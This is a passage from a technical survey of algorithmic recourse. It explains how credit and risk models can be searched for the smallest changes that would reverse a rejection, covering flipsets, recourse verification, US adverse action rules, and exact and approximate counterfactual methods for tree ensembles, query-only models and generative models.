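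An exact search can return bad advice when the model is flawed. In this audit, under the model trained on everyone, one change listed in a 28-year-old's flipset is to have one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. The model gives such late payments a weight of +0.85, so missing a payment does raise the score. Forbidding increases in that feature would have blocked the advice without changing the weight.

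The third audit covered 1,000 German loan applicants with 26 features. Ustun and colleagues left sex out of the training data, so a man and a woman with identical features get the same score and the same cheapest action. Among people with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk, the distribution of the cost of recourse still differed between men and women, which must come from other features that vary with sex. The matching was rough. In the paper's example, the woman asked for a loan of $7,432 and the man asked for $15,857. The audit is good evidence that omitting sex doesn't guarantee equal recourse, but we can't infer much about the size of the gap in real lending from a sample this small.

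### What a flipset leaves out

A flipset lists only the features to change, and people may change others without knowing they matter. Suppose the applicant opens the account and earns 10 more, but also borrows another thousand. The score is then −0.1 and the bank rejects the application again. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the features that must stay the same, or choosing actions that go past the boundary by a safe margin.

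Flipsets also reveal how the model weights its features. If earning 20 thousand more or owing 10 thousand less would each be just enough to flip the decision, the applicant can infer that a thousand of debt counts twice as much as a thousand of income. People who pool enough flipsets could reconstruct the whole formula. Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced attempt to reverse-engineer the Schufa credit score in Germany, and propose calculating the minimum number of actions needed to copy a model.

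The guarantees apply only to linear models. For other models, Ustun and colleagues suggest fitting a linear approximation of the model near the person's feature values. This may find an action that works, but it can't prove that none exists.

### From finding actions to verifying recourse

In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) made the proof the main goal. In what they call recourse verification, a method gives an action, proves that none exists, or abstains. Their example is a lender that knows only whether people have applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both features can switch from no to yes but not back. The most accurate classifier for their 150 invented borrowers rejects the 42 for whom both are true. None of these people can change either feature, and 15 of them would have repaid.

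Their method lists every profile that a person could attain, called the reachable set, and checks the model's decision on each one. If the loan applicant can change only the savings account, the reachable set has two profiles, with scores of −1 and −0.5. The bank rejects both, so the applicant can't get the loan by changing the savings account. The method needs only the model's decisions, so it also works for neural networks and tree ensembles. A lender can reuse the same reachable sets to test many models.

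A reachable set grows exponentially with the number of features. Kothari and colleagues reduce the work by splitting the features into groups that don't constrain each other, listing the options for each group and combining them. If the list is still incomplete, the method can confirm that recourse exists when it finds an approved profile, but otherwise the result is inconclusive. It can't prove that recourse is impossible for continuous features, because they have infinitely many values.

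They used reachable sets to check the 2019 software on three credit datasets, this time with constraints that link features. For example, two more years of account history must add two years to a person's age. The table gives their results for logistic regression as percentages of the people the model rejected.

| Dataset | No recourse exists | 2019 software returns an action | Returned action is impossible |
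|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity | 22.2% | 85.9% | 41.1% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 84.4% | 40.7% |

On Give Me Some Credit, the number of people for whom the software returned an action equaled the number who had recourse, but nearly half of its actions were impossible. Kothari and colleagues treated the software as able to enforce only limits on single features, and the impossible actions broke constraints that link features. The 2019 program can include some linking constraints, so these results are evidence against the software as they ran it more than against integer programming, which they also use to build the reachable sets.

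A proof of no recourse depends on its action set, but it still holds if that set is too generous, because removing actions can't create recourse. A finding that recourse exists may then be wrong, since the action that works may be one the person can't take. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend auditing with constraints that nobody disputes, and using the results to flag harmful models but never to certify safe ones. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) likewise argues that constraints shared by everyone don't make a recommendation feasible for a particular person.

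These audits can also guide the choice of model. On the FICO data, a random forest and a boosted tree model were about equally accurate, but 31.3% of the people rejected by the forest had no recourse, compared with 22.3% of those rejected by the boosted trees.

### Proofs for whole groups, and weaker guarantees for harder models

Checking people one at a time doesn't show whether applicants outside the data have recourse. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, search for the largest range of profiles in which nobody has recourse. Their tool, ReVer, proves each result with a Farkas certificate, a set of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction.

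At the invented bank, for example, no one who earns at most 40, owes at least 10 and can change only the savings account has recourse, including people the bank has never seen. With the savings account at its maximum of 1, the highest possible score in this group is 0.05 × 40 − 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 − 2 = −0.5, and approval requires at least 0.

Lawless and colleagues compared ReVer with checks on individual records for 155 groups in the FICO data. For 37.4% of the groups, checking the training records wrongly indicated that everyone in the group had recourse. They also audited a public scoring tool for criminal sentencing in Pennsylvania without any data on defendants. They held only age and gender fixed and let every part of a person's criminal history change, but ReVer still found two groups that could never get a low-risk score. ReVer works only for linear models, and they expect the equivalent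 problem for tree ensembles to be too large to solve the same way.

When nobody can list all the reachable profiles, *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) samples them and estimates how often the model gives the desired result. This provides a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. If the model rejects all of 300 independently sampled profiles, one can say with 95% confidence that it would approve less than about 1% of the profiles being sampled, though it could still approve a few of them.

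*CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) builds recourse into the training of boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. A lender sets an effort budget, measured in percentile shifts, and the share of rejected people who should have recourse within it. CERBO goes through the trees in order, commits each person to a branch they can reach within the budget, and adds the lowest output still possible there. If the total is above zero, the person is guaranteed to have recourse within the budget. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because other branches might have worked. In simulated deployments, CERBO guaranteed recourse to 70% of rejected people in 11 of 12 settings, compared with 2 for RABIT, the earlier method it extends.

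Some newer models predict from labelled examples supplied with each new case, so they have no fixed decision rule for a proof to cover. In *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that, for a simplified model of this kind, one immutable feature can still leave people without recourse if the other features have limits. They also note that different examples can change both the decision and the recommended action. A proof of no recourse therefore holds only for the examples the model was given.

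### What US lenders must tell rejected applicants

Ustun and colleagues proposed adding flipsets to the adverse action notices that US lenders already send. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires these notices, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B sets out their contents. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. A rejection must include the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

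The reasons don't have to tell applicants what to do. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. It doesn't require a set number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help. One accepted way to choose them is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and to name the largest shortfalls.

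The reasons this method gives can differ from the changes in the easiest action. Suppose people who just pass at the invented bank typically earn 44, owe 2 and have no savings account. The applicant falls short of them by 0.8 points on debt and 0.2 on income, so the notice would list debt first and wouldn't mention the account. But the easiest action includes opening an account and leaves debt unchanged. A flipset would therefore add information to the notice, but it couldn't replace the reasons the law requires.

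Complex models don't exempt a lender from these duties. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that a lender can't excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying that its algorithm is too opaque. On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew that circular and a related one from 2023, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). The withdrawal removed the CFPB's interpretation but not Regulation B itself, whose commentary still requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored.

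Colorado will add to these duties on 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that the AI used to deny them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). These rights would help an applicant whose file lists the wrong debt, but one whose file is accurate would still have to work out what change would be enough to get approved.

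## Tree ensembles and query-only models: searching without gradients

The integer program of Ustun and colleagues needs a linear score, and gradient search needs a score with slopes. Tree ensembles have neither kind of score. A decision tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they earn at least 50, and gives everyone at the same leaf the same output. An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* that these models perform well on tabular data, which is common in finance and justice.

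### Flat everywhere except at the jumps

Suppose the invented bank replaces its formula with three decision trees, each with a single question. The first votes to approve anyone who earns at least 50, the second anyone who owes at most 8, and the third anyone with a savings account. The bank lends if at least two trees vote to approve. The applicant earns 40, owes 10 and has no savings account, so all three trees vote against the loan. The costs are the same as before.

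| Change | Votes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open account | 1 | 0.5 |
| Debt −2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Income +10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Debt −2, open account | 2 | 1.0 |
| Income +10, open account | 2 | 1.5 |
| Income +10, debt −2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The cheapest action that works is to pay off 2 of debt and open the account, at a cost of 1.0. Gradient search can't find it. The number of votes stays at zero whether the applicant earns 41 or 49, so the slope there is zero. At 50 the count jumps, so the slope is undefined. In the objective of Wachter and colleagues, the penalty for missing the target therefore gives no direction, and only the distance term has a slope. That term pulls the search back to the applicant's present profile from every starting point, even one that the bank would approve.

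The same flatness makes an exact search possible. Kanamori and colleagues represent a tree as a set of boxes, one for each leaf, with a constant output inside each box. Overlaying the boxes from all the trees produces smaller boxes in which the whole ensemble's output is constant. The lowest-cost profile in each smaller box is the one nearest to the applicant, so a generator only has to compare boxes. A grid built from the trees' thresholds never raises the cost, unlike the coarse grids used with linear scores.

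The bank's three trees produce only eight boxes. Ten features with nine thresholds each would produce ten billion.

### Why many trees are harder than one

Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking* that, for a single tree, a generator can list the leaves that give the desired decision and choose the one that requires the smallest change. Because trees in an ensemble share features, a change that switches one tree to the desired decision may switch another away from it.

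Tolomei and colleagues cite a proof that a problem like this is NP-hard. The proof rests on DNF-MAXSAT, a known hard problem in which the goal is to find how many conditions from a list, such as "A and C but not B", can hold at once. Each condition can be turned into a tree that approves only people who meet every part of it. Finding a profile with k votes then means finding one that satisfies k conditions. A fast method that worked for every forest would therefore also solve DNF-MAXSAT quickly.

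NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and solvers often do much better on the forests people train. Cui and colleagues wrote the search as an integer program in 2015. As Parmentier and Vidal (2021) describe it in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, the program has a binary variable for each level of each feature and another for each leaf of each tree. Constraints keep the leaves consistent, so that a solution can't combine a leaf that requires the applicant to earn over 50 with a leaf from another tree that requires them to earn under 45.

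For the bank's three trees, the program reduces to

minimise 1.0 i + 0.5 b + 0.5 s subject to i + b + s ≥ 2

where i, b and s are each 0 or 1, and stand for raising income to 50, cutting debt to 8 and opening the account. The solution is b = s = 1. In a real forest, the number of binary variables grows with the number of leaves, which can double with each extra level of depth.

### MACE: a sequence of yes-or-no problems

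Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, borrowed their method, MACE, from software verification. It translates the model into a logical formula. The bank's income tree, with v as its vote, becomes

(income ≥ 50 and v = 1) or (income < 50 and v = 0)

MACE combines the formulas for all the trees with three conditions: the votes add up to at least two, the distance is at most some limit δ, and immutable features keep their values. It then runs an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

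Each run shows only whether an approved profile exists within distance δ. To find the smallest such distance, MACE repeatedly halves the range that could contain it. For the applicant, all three changes together amount to a distance of 2.0, so the search can start with a range of 0 to 2.

| Limit on cost | Result | Smallest cost lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt −2, open account | 0 and 1 |
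| 0.5 | Proof that none exists | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | Proof that none exists | 0.75 and 1 |
| 0.875 | Proof that none exists | 0.875 and 1 |

MACE stops when the range is narrower than a chosen tolerance. By then it has found an action whose distance is within the tolerance of the minimum, and has proved a lower limit on the distance of any other. On MACE's 0-to-1 distance scale, a tolerance of 0.001 takes about ten runs, and 0.00001 about seventeen.

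MACE is "model-agnostic" in that it handles any model that can be written as a simple program, including neural networks. Each unit of a network becomes an either-or condition that outputs the unit's input if it is positive and zero otherwise. But MACE needs the complete model, so it can't work from queries alone.

Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on 500 rejected people from each of three datasets on income, credit and reoffending. MACE found a counterfactual for everyone. For random forests with an L1 distance and a tolerance of 0.001, it took an average of 11 to 56 seconds per person. It was much slower on neural networks, taking over nine hours per person on the income data for a network with just two hidden layers of ten neurons.

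The income data also showed how much the forest depended on age. Under the L1 distance, the nearest counterfactual changed the person's age in 20.4% of cases. When Karimi and colleagues held age fixed for those people, the distance to the nearest counterfactual doubled on average. Because their method is exact, the increase can't come from a search that missed a closer counterfactual.

### OCEAN: one unit of flow through each tree

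Parmentier and Vidal went back to integer programming and cut the number of binary variables. In their method, OCEAN, one unit of flow enters each tree at the root and runs down to a leaf. With y for the flow through a node, each tree has the constraints

y(root) = 1

y(node) = y(left child) + y(right child)

total flow to left children at depth d ≤ λ(d)

total flow to right children at depth d ≤ 1 − λ(d)

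Only the λ's have to be binary. If λ(d) is 1, nothing can flow right at that depth, so the whole unit goes left; if it is 0, the whole unit goes right. Parmentier and Vidal prove that the flow always reaches a single leaf undivided, even though the y's may be fractional. A tree with five levels of questions can have 32 leaves, but it needs only five λ's.

More variables record which side of each threshold the new profile is on. Their values must be consistent with each other, since nobody can earn more than 50 without also earning more than 45, and with the route through every tree. A final constraint requires the ensemble to produce the desired decision. On the income data, the resulting program had 18,330 non-zero coefficients, compared with 163,605 in the older formulation.

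Parmentier and Vidal compared the methods on forests of 100 trees with up to five levels, using 20 rejected people from each of eight datasets. The "earlier program" in the table is their own implementation of Cui and colleagues' approach with later extensions. Feature tweaking is a faster, approximate method. The times are averages per person, and the runs had a limit of 900 seconds.

| Dataset (features) | Feature tweaking | MACE | Earlier program | OCEAN |
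|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (5) | 22.7 s, 4.5 × optimum | 15.8 s | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| Income (11) | 3.0 s, 15.9 × optimum | 20.6 s | 28.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Credit cards (14) | 29.4 s, 10.2 × optimum | 41.3 s | 5.5 s | 1.3 s |
| Students (30) | Found none | Over 900 s | 69.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Online news (47) | 10.1 s, 31.7 × optimum | Over 900 s | Over 900 s | 3.0 s |

On the credit card data, MACE's distances were 1.2 times the optimum. Its guarantee allows a fixed tolerance, which makes a large relative difference when the nearest approved profile is very close. OCEAN took between 0.5 and 3 seconds on all eight datasets, fast enough for a lender to compute an answer while the applicant waits.

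The lowest-cost counterfactual may be an unusual profile, so Parmentier and Vidal let OCEAN use an isolation forest, a set of random trees that separate unusual records from the rest after only a few splits. Requiring a long enough average path through these trees rules out the most unusual profiles. On the credit card data, none of the 20 lowest-cost counterfactuals met this requirement. Enforcing it raised the average cost from 0.03 to 0.56 and the time from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds.

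The share that passes depends heavily on the set-up. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) ran OCEAN on the same dataset with a refined outlier score, searching for changes from rejection to approval and from approval to rejection. In their tests, 70% of the cheapest counterfactuals passed.

### Newer exact solvers

Khouna and colleagues, including OCEAN co-author Vidal, also introduced a faster method called CPCF. It uses constraint programming, in which a solver repeatedly deletes values that can no longer be part of any solution. CPCF represents each numerical feature with one variable, the number of the interval that the feature's value falls in. If the applicant's income has to be in interval 2 or higher, the solver immediately removes every leaf that requires interval 1.

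They compared CPCF, OCEAN, MACE and MaxSAT, a solver based on weighted logical clauses, on ten datasets. The best choice depended on how the trees vote. When each tree casts one whole vote, as at the invented bank, MaxSAT was usually fastest. When trees contribute probabilities, the logical formulas become very large and CPCF did best, with median times of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds per person, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. MACE came first in one of 3,380 comparisons.

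These times don't contradict the earlier results, because they include building the optimisation problem and because Khouna and colleagues ran OCEAN with stricter numerical settings than its inventors did. Once the problem was built, CPCF and OCEAN took about equally long, so a lender that builds it once and reuses it for every applicant would gain little by switching. Both methods can also stop early and report the best action found so far, with a limit on how far it can be from the optimum.

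### Two approximations and what they give up

Feature tweaking works on one tree at a time. In each tree that votes against the person, it takes each approving leaf and builds a profile that just passes every test on the path to that leaf. It then runs the complete forest on these profiles and keeps the one that flips the overall decision with the smallest change. Tolomei and colleagues developed the method at Yahoo to suggest how advertisers could turn low-quality online adverts into high-quality ones.

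Feature tweaking does not combine changes from different trees. At the invented bank it would try an income just over 50, a debt just under 8, and a savings account, each on its own. Each wins only one tree's vote, so the method would find nothing, even though an action with a cost of 1.0 exists. It succeeds more often in larger forests, where a single path often tests several features and a change that wins one tree's vote often wins others. But it can still fail completely, as it did on the student data.

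It can also make needless changes. As Tolomei and colleagues write the rule, it moves every feature on the path to just past its threshold, including features that already pass. If the path requires a debt below 8, someone who owes 3 would get a recommended debt of just under 8.

FOCUS, by Lucic and colleagues, keeps gradient search and changes the model instead. Parmentier and Vidal describe how it replaces the sharp splits in the trees with sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped curves. The bank's income test might become

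vote = 1 / (1 + exp(−σ (income − 50)))

where σ sets how steep the curve is. With σ at 0.1, the applicant's income of 40 earns 0.27 of a vote, and each extra thousand adds about 0.02, so gradient search has a slope to follow. With σ at 1, the curve is much closer to the real tree, but the same income earns 0.00005 of a vote and the slope almost vanishes.

FOCUS therefore searches a smoothed approximation of the model, which can disagree with the original trees. For example, smoothed votes of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.45 add up to 1.5, half of the three votes, although only one real tree approves. Users have to check the method's results against the original trees. Like other gradient searches, FOCUS can't prove that its action is the cheapest.

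### Growing Spheres: samples at increasing distance

An outside auditor may not have the trees at all, only a way to submit a profile and see the decision. Growing Spheres, which Laugel and colleagues proposed in 2018, needs nothing more. It works as follows, with the settings that Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets*, used:

1. Draw 2,000 random profiles from a small ball around the person and query the model on each.
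2. If the model approves any of them, shrink the ball to a tenth of its radius and draw again, until it approves none.
3. Draw from a ring just outside the ball, then from rings further and further out, until the model approves at least one profile.
4. Keep the approved profile that is closest to the person.
5. Reset its changed features to their original values one at a time, and keep each reset that doesn't undo the approval.

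Suppose the closest approved sample for the loan applicant has an income of 43, a debt of 7 and a savings account. Resetting the income to 40 still leaves two votes for approval, so the last step resets it. Resetting the debt or the account would lose the loan, so those changes stay. The result has a cost of 1.25, compared with the optimum of 1.0, because the last step resets a feature completely or not at all and never tries a debt of 8.

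More samples improve the result on average, but the number needed rises quickly with the number of features. Tabei allowed the method up to 10,000 queries for each of 400 people, and it found a usable counterfactual for 12 of them. At 2,000 samples per layer, that budget covers only about five layers. Tabei also adapted the method to categorical features and accepted only counterfactuals that changed at most five features, so the result reflects this set-up more than the original algorithm.

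### MOC: a set of trade-offs

A generator that minimises a single number needs the trade-off between distance, sparsity and plausibility to be fixed in advance. Multi-Objective Counterfactuals (MOC), which Dandl and colleagues published in 2020, avoids this by scoring each candidate on four separate objectives: how far its prediction is from the desired one, how far it is from the original profile, how many features changed, and how far it is from real data.

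MOC discards a candidate if another is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Under the bank's original formula, the cheapest action costs 1.5 and changes two features, while the cheapest single-feature action costs 2.0. MOC keeps both because the first has a lower cost and the second changes fewer features. Paying off all the debt also changes one feature but costs 2.5, so MOC would discard it based on these two objectives.

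The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of candidate profiles, keeps the better ones, and produces new ones by mixing features from two parents and making random changes. Mixing can solve the problem that feature tweaking can't. One parent might have a debt of 8 and no account, and the other a debt of 10 and an account. Each gets one vote, but a child that inherits the lower debt and the account gets two. This works best if the model returns a score or a vote count. If it returns only "rejected", the search can't distinguish either parent from a profile with no votes.

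MOC returns a list of candidates rather than a single answer, and it cannot prove that any of them is optimal. A candidate that no other candidate beats may still be worse than a profile the search never produced. The applicant has to choose from the list, which is an advantage if they know their circumstances better than the bank does.

### When every query is expensive

A search can make thousands of queries when a model runs in microseconds. But classifiers that predict from labelled examples supplied with each case are large neural networks, and every query requires a full run of the network. Dong and colleagues designed a search for these classifiers, called ASR-ICL, that is limited to 150 queries per person.

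ASR-ICL draws a group of at most five features, holds the others fixed, and uses a standard query-only optimiser to look for a low-cost change within the group. The optimiser minimises a penalty of 1 for failing to flip the decision, plus a weighted cost. ASR-ICL then updates a score for each feature in the group, so that features from successful groups are more likely to be drawn again.

Dong and colleagues tested it on five datasets and seven models, including two specialised tabular models and several general language models. They also ran DiCE, FACE and the software of Ustun and colleagues, but on ordinary trained classifiers, so differences in cost may come from the classifiers. The fair comparison is with the same kind of query-only search run over all features at once.

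On Australian credit data with 14 features, both searches always flipped the decisions of TabPFN-2.5, one of the specialised models. ASR-ICL averaged 27 queries and a cost of 3.8, while the full search averaged 144 queries and a cost of 12.9. Part of this gap arises because ASR-ICL can change at most four of the 14 features. The restriction also lowers its success rate. For three of the seven models, ASR-ICL flipped only 79% to 87% of the decisions, while the full search flipped all of them.

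A person's recourse can also depend on the order of the examples given to the model, which are other people's records. On data about reoffending, ASR-ICL with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, always succeeded when the model saw a balanced set of 32 examples. It succeeded half the time when all the examples with one of the two outcomes came first.

Tabei used a language model to propose the changes rather than to make the decision. The method, ReCo-MCTS, builds a tree of candidate profiles, starting from the rejected person. Each round, it picks a profile that has led to good results or that it has rarely tried. It gives the language model this profile and a record of earlier attempts, and asks for five sets of edits. It discards edits that break the rules, queries the classifier on the rest, and uses the results to choose the next profile. The search ends after 30 calls to the language model.

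It is designed to find as many different working actions as possible. Tabei compared it with DiCE, which returns varied sets of counterfactuals, on 100 people from each of four datasets. Small numerical variations of the same action counted once.

| | ReCo-MCTS | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Different actions found per person | 75.2 | 21.0 |
| People with at least one action | 395 of 400 | 398 of 400 |
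| Features changed, average by dataset | 3.7 to 4.7 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| Classifier queries per person | 127 | 10,000 |
| Language model calls per person | 30 | 0 |
| Time per person | 232 s | 1.0 s |

The two methods had different budgets, so the table doesn't show that either is more efficient. ReCo-MCTS makes sense if queries to the classifier are scarce, because DiCE returned nothing when limited to 1,000 queries. If queries are plentiful, DiCE finds suggestions for nearly everyone in a second, and its suggestions require about half as many changes. An applicant also probably wouldn't read 75 suggestions. A list that long is more useful to an adviser, who could pick the few that suit the applicant.

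### Access, optimality and running time

| Method | Access needed | Guarantee | Reported effort per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | Complete model | Within a set tolerance of the optimum | 11 to 56 s for forests |
| OCEAN | All trees | Optimal | 0.5 to 3 s |
| CPCF | All trees | Optimal | 1.4 to 12 s, including set-up |
| Feature tweaking | All trees | Optimal only for a single tree | 3 to 29 s |
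| FOCUS | All trees | None | – |
| Growing Spheres | Decisions | None | Up to 10,000 queries |
| MOC | Predictions | None | – |
| ASR-ICL | Decisions | None | Up to 150 queries |
| ReCo-MCTS | Decisions, ideally with scores | None | 232 s and 30 language model calls |

The times come from different computers, datasets and settings, so only large differences are informative. Even so, approximate methods are no longer faster than exact ones for forests of ordinary size. OCEAN was faster than feature tweaking on every dataset in Parmentier and Vidal's comparison, and it never recommended a larger change. A lender with access to its own trees therefore has little reason to give applicants anything other than the smallest change that would reverse its decision.

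People outside the lender can't get the same guarantee by making more queries. The exact methods work because they use every threshold in the model, which reduces infinitely many profiles to a finite number of boxes. Someone with only queries can locate one threshold precisely, for example by testing debts between 7 and 9 with the account open, but they can't rule out a small box of approved profiles that none of their queries has hit. The reachable sets of Kothari and colleagues avoid this problem, but only when there are few enough attainable profiles to list in full.

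## Staying near real applicants: FACE and the generative models

An exact search returns the closest approved profile even if no applicant has ever had one like it. A classifier gives a decision for every combination of features, including those absent from its training data, where an approval may be an accident of training. Several generators therefore use data about real applicants to keep their recommendations realistic.

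### Approvals that no past case supports

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed a test for such accidents. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that doesn't cross the decision boundary connects it to a correctly classified training case with the same decision. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that contains no such case.

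Suppose the bank's next forest approves people who earn between 43 and 44, owe 10 and have no savings account, but rejects everyone who earns slightly more or less. The invented loan applicant's cheapest action would be a raise of 3, at a cost of 0.3. But the bank may never have lent to anyone with that profile, so its records would contain no evidence that such people repay.

Laugel and colleagues find pockets by drawing a ball around a person, just large enough to reach the nearest correctly classified case with the other decision. They sample points throughout the ball, keep those that get the other decision, and link the ones that lie close together. If a group of linked points never connects to a training case, even after the search extends outward, its points are unjustified.

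They tested forests of 200 trees on four datasets, and a support vector classifier on one of them. Between 29% and 81% of cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, with the highest share in data on reoffending. The share also varied by model. On Boston housing data, it was 63% for the forest and 29% for the support vector classifier.

A pocket does harm only if a generator returns a counterfactual from it. Laugel and colleagues ran three generators, including Growing Spheres, on cases where at least a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified. On the housing and reoffending data, 84% to 100% of the results were justified, though the share fell to 63% on a small dataset of iris flowers. These generators often missed the pockets, but an exact solver will return a profile from a pocket whenever that profile is the closest approved one.

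Justification also doesn't guarantee a realistic profile. Logistic regression has no isolated pockets of approval, because everyone it approves lies on the same side of a single flat boundary, but it can still approve combinations of income, debt and savings that nobody has.

### FACE: a route through past applicants

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, argue that both the new profile and the route to it should be realistic. A low-skilled mortgage applicant, for example, may find it hard to double their salary without first gaining skills. FACE looks for a chain of real people that leads from the applicant to someone the model approves.

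1. Treat every person in the data as a point in a graph. Join two people if they are no further apart than a set limit and the change between them is allowed. A rule can forbid edges between people of different sexes, for example, or edges that lower someone's age.
2. Give each edge a weight that rises with its length and with how sparse the data are around it.
3. List the possible targets, which are people whom the model approves with enough confidence and who have enough similar people around them.
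4. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to find the path with the lowest total weight from the applicant to a target.

In their experiments, Poyiadzi and colleagues used the weight

weight = −log(density at the edge's midpoint) × length

One version of FACE estimates the density by placing a small smooth hump over each person in the data and adding up the humps. Two others infer it from the distances between neighbours.

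| Route | Length | Density | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct edge | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 × 2.30 = 4.6 |
| Two edges of 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.4 × 0.69 = 1.7 |

FACE chooses the second route, although it is 20% longer, because it passes through profiles that more people have.

This preference depends on the scale of the densities. Densities usually fall as features are added, because the same people are spread over a larger space. If both densities in the table were 10,000 times lower, the direct edge would weigh 23.0 and the longer route 23.8, so FACE would choose the direct edge. Users can supply a different weight function, and may need to when the number of features changes.

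### What a path adds and where it runs out

A path gives the applicant intermediate goals. It might pass through someone who earns 42 and has a savings account, then someone who earns 46, and end with a borrower who earns 52. Each stage matches a real person's profile. But these are different people, and perhaps none of them ever moved from one stage to the next, so the path doesn't show that one profile leads to another.

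Software may also discard the path that FACE finds. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used the version of FACE in CARLA, a library of recourse generators, which returns only the final profile, and then applied the changes in a random order. *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that this final profile is an actual record from the data. Copying a whole record can mean changing many features, including some that have little to do with the decision.

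FACE works least well where data are thin. On an artificial dataset, Poyiadzi and colleagues let each point connect to two neighbours within a distance of 0.25, and FACE found no counterfactual. With four neighbours and a limit of 0.35, it found what they considered a good one. With ten neighbours and a limit of 0.80, it found a bad one. A failed search may therefore mean only that the settings were too strict, whereas integer programming can prove that no counterfactual exists. People with unusual profiles need looser settings to get any answer, but those settings let FACE connect points across regions with no data.

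A long edge can also pass FACE's density check at its midpoint but cross a gap in the data elsewhere. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) proposes sampling the density at several points along each edge. Its method builds a small graph towards a known counterfactual instead of one graph for the entire dataset.

CARLA's version of FACE also scales poorly because it stores an entry for every pair of people. A dataset of 150,000 borrowers would need 22.5 billion entries, so *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* used only a fraction of the data, which leaves people with unusual profiles even fewer neighbours.

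In their only other experiment with FACE, Poyiadzi and colleagues turned a handwritten zero into an eight through a series of real images. They didn't test the method on data about people.

### Searching among codes: REVISE and C-CHVAE

A generator can also learn what applicants look like and create new profiles that resemble them. A variational autoencoder does this with two neural networks. The encoder compresses a profile into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder turns a code back into a profile. Because the decoder is trained on real people's profiles, most codes close to a real person's code should produce believable profiles.

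REVISE, which Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, combines this with gradient search. It encodes the rejected person and then adjusts the code z step by step to reduce

loss(f(decode(z)), approval) + λ × distance(x, decode(z))

It stops when the classifier approves the decoded profile. The classifier must have gradients, as it must for the search of Wachter and colleagues.

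*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) introduces C-CHVAE, which needs only the classifier's decisions. Like Growing Spheres, it draws random samples at increasing distances, but the samples are codes instead of profiles. It decodes each code, queries the classifier, and keeps the approved profile whose code is closest to the person's own. The decoder also receives the person's immutable features, so the method looks for changes typical of people who share those features.

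C-CHVAE needs no cost function for the original features, which Pawelczyk and colleagues present as an advantage. But the distance between codes may not match the effort a change takes. Suppose that moving the applicant's code by 0.3 in one direction raises income by 20, while moving it by 0.5 in another opens a savings account and raises income by 10. C-CHVAE would recommend the first change because the code moves less, even though that change takes 2.0 units of effort and the second takes 1.5.

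When Joshi and colleagues raised λ from 0.00001 to 10 for a linear classifier on credit card customers, the average code distance rose about seventyfold, from 0.0067 to 0.477, but the average distance between the original and recommended features stayed at about 3,607. Even a tiny move in code space produced that feature distance, so much of it may arise because the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the original profile exactly.

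Profiles from a decoder can also be impossible. For one customer, REVISE recommended a most recent bill of 2,060 but a highest bill of 1,549 over a six-month period that includes the most recent bill. It also recommended cutting the total number of months overdue from 12 to 0.4, which would require changing the past.

C-CHVAE kept people closer to the data in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests. In one test, they created three clusters of people and a classifier that used only the second feature. Growing Spheres and Ustun and colleagues' software changed only that feature, which moved one cluster into an empty corner, while C-CHVAE moved most people to places where the data were dense. On the Give Me Some Credit data, C-CHVAE's recommendations were outliers less often than those of three other methods, by up to 20 percentage points, but they required larger percentile shifts.

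### GenRe: learning from pairs

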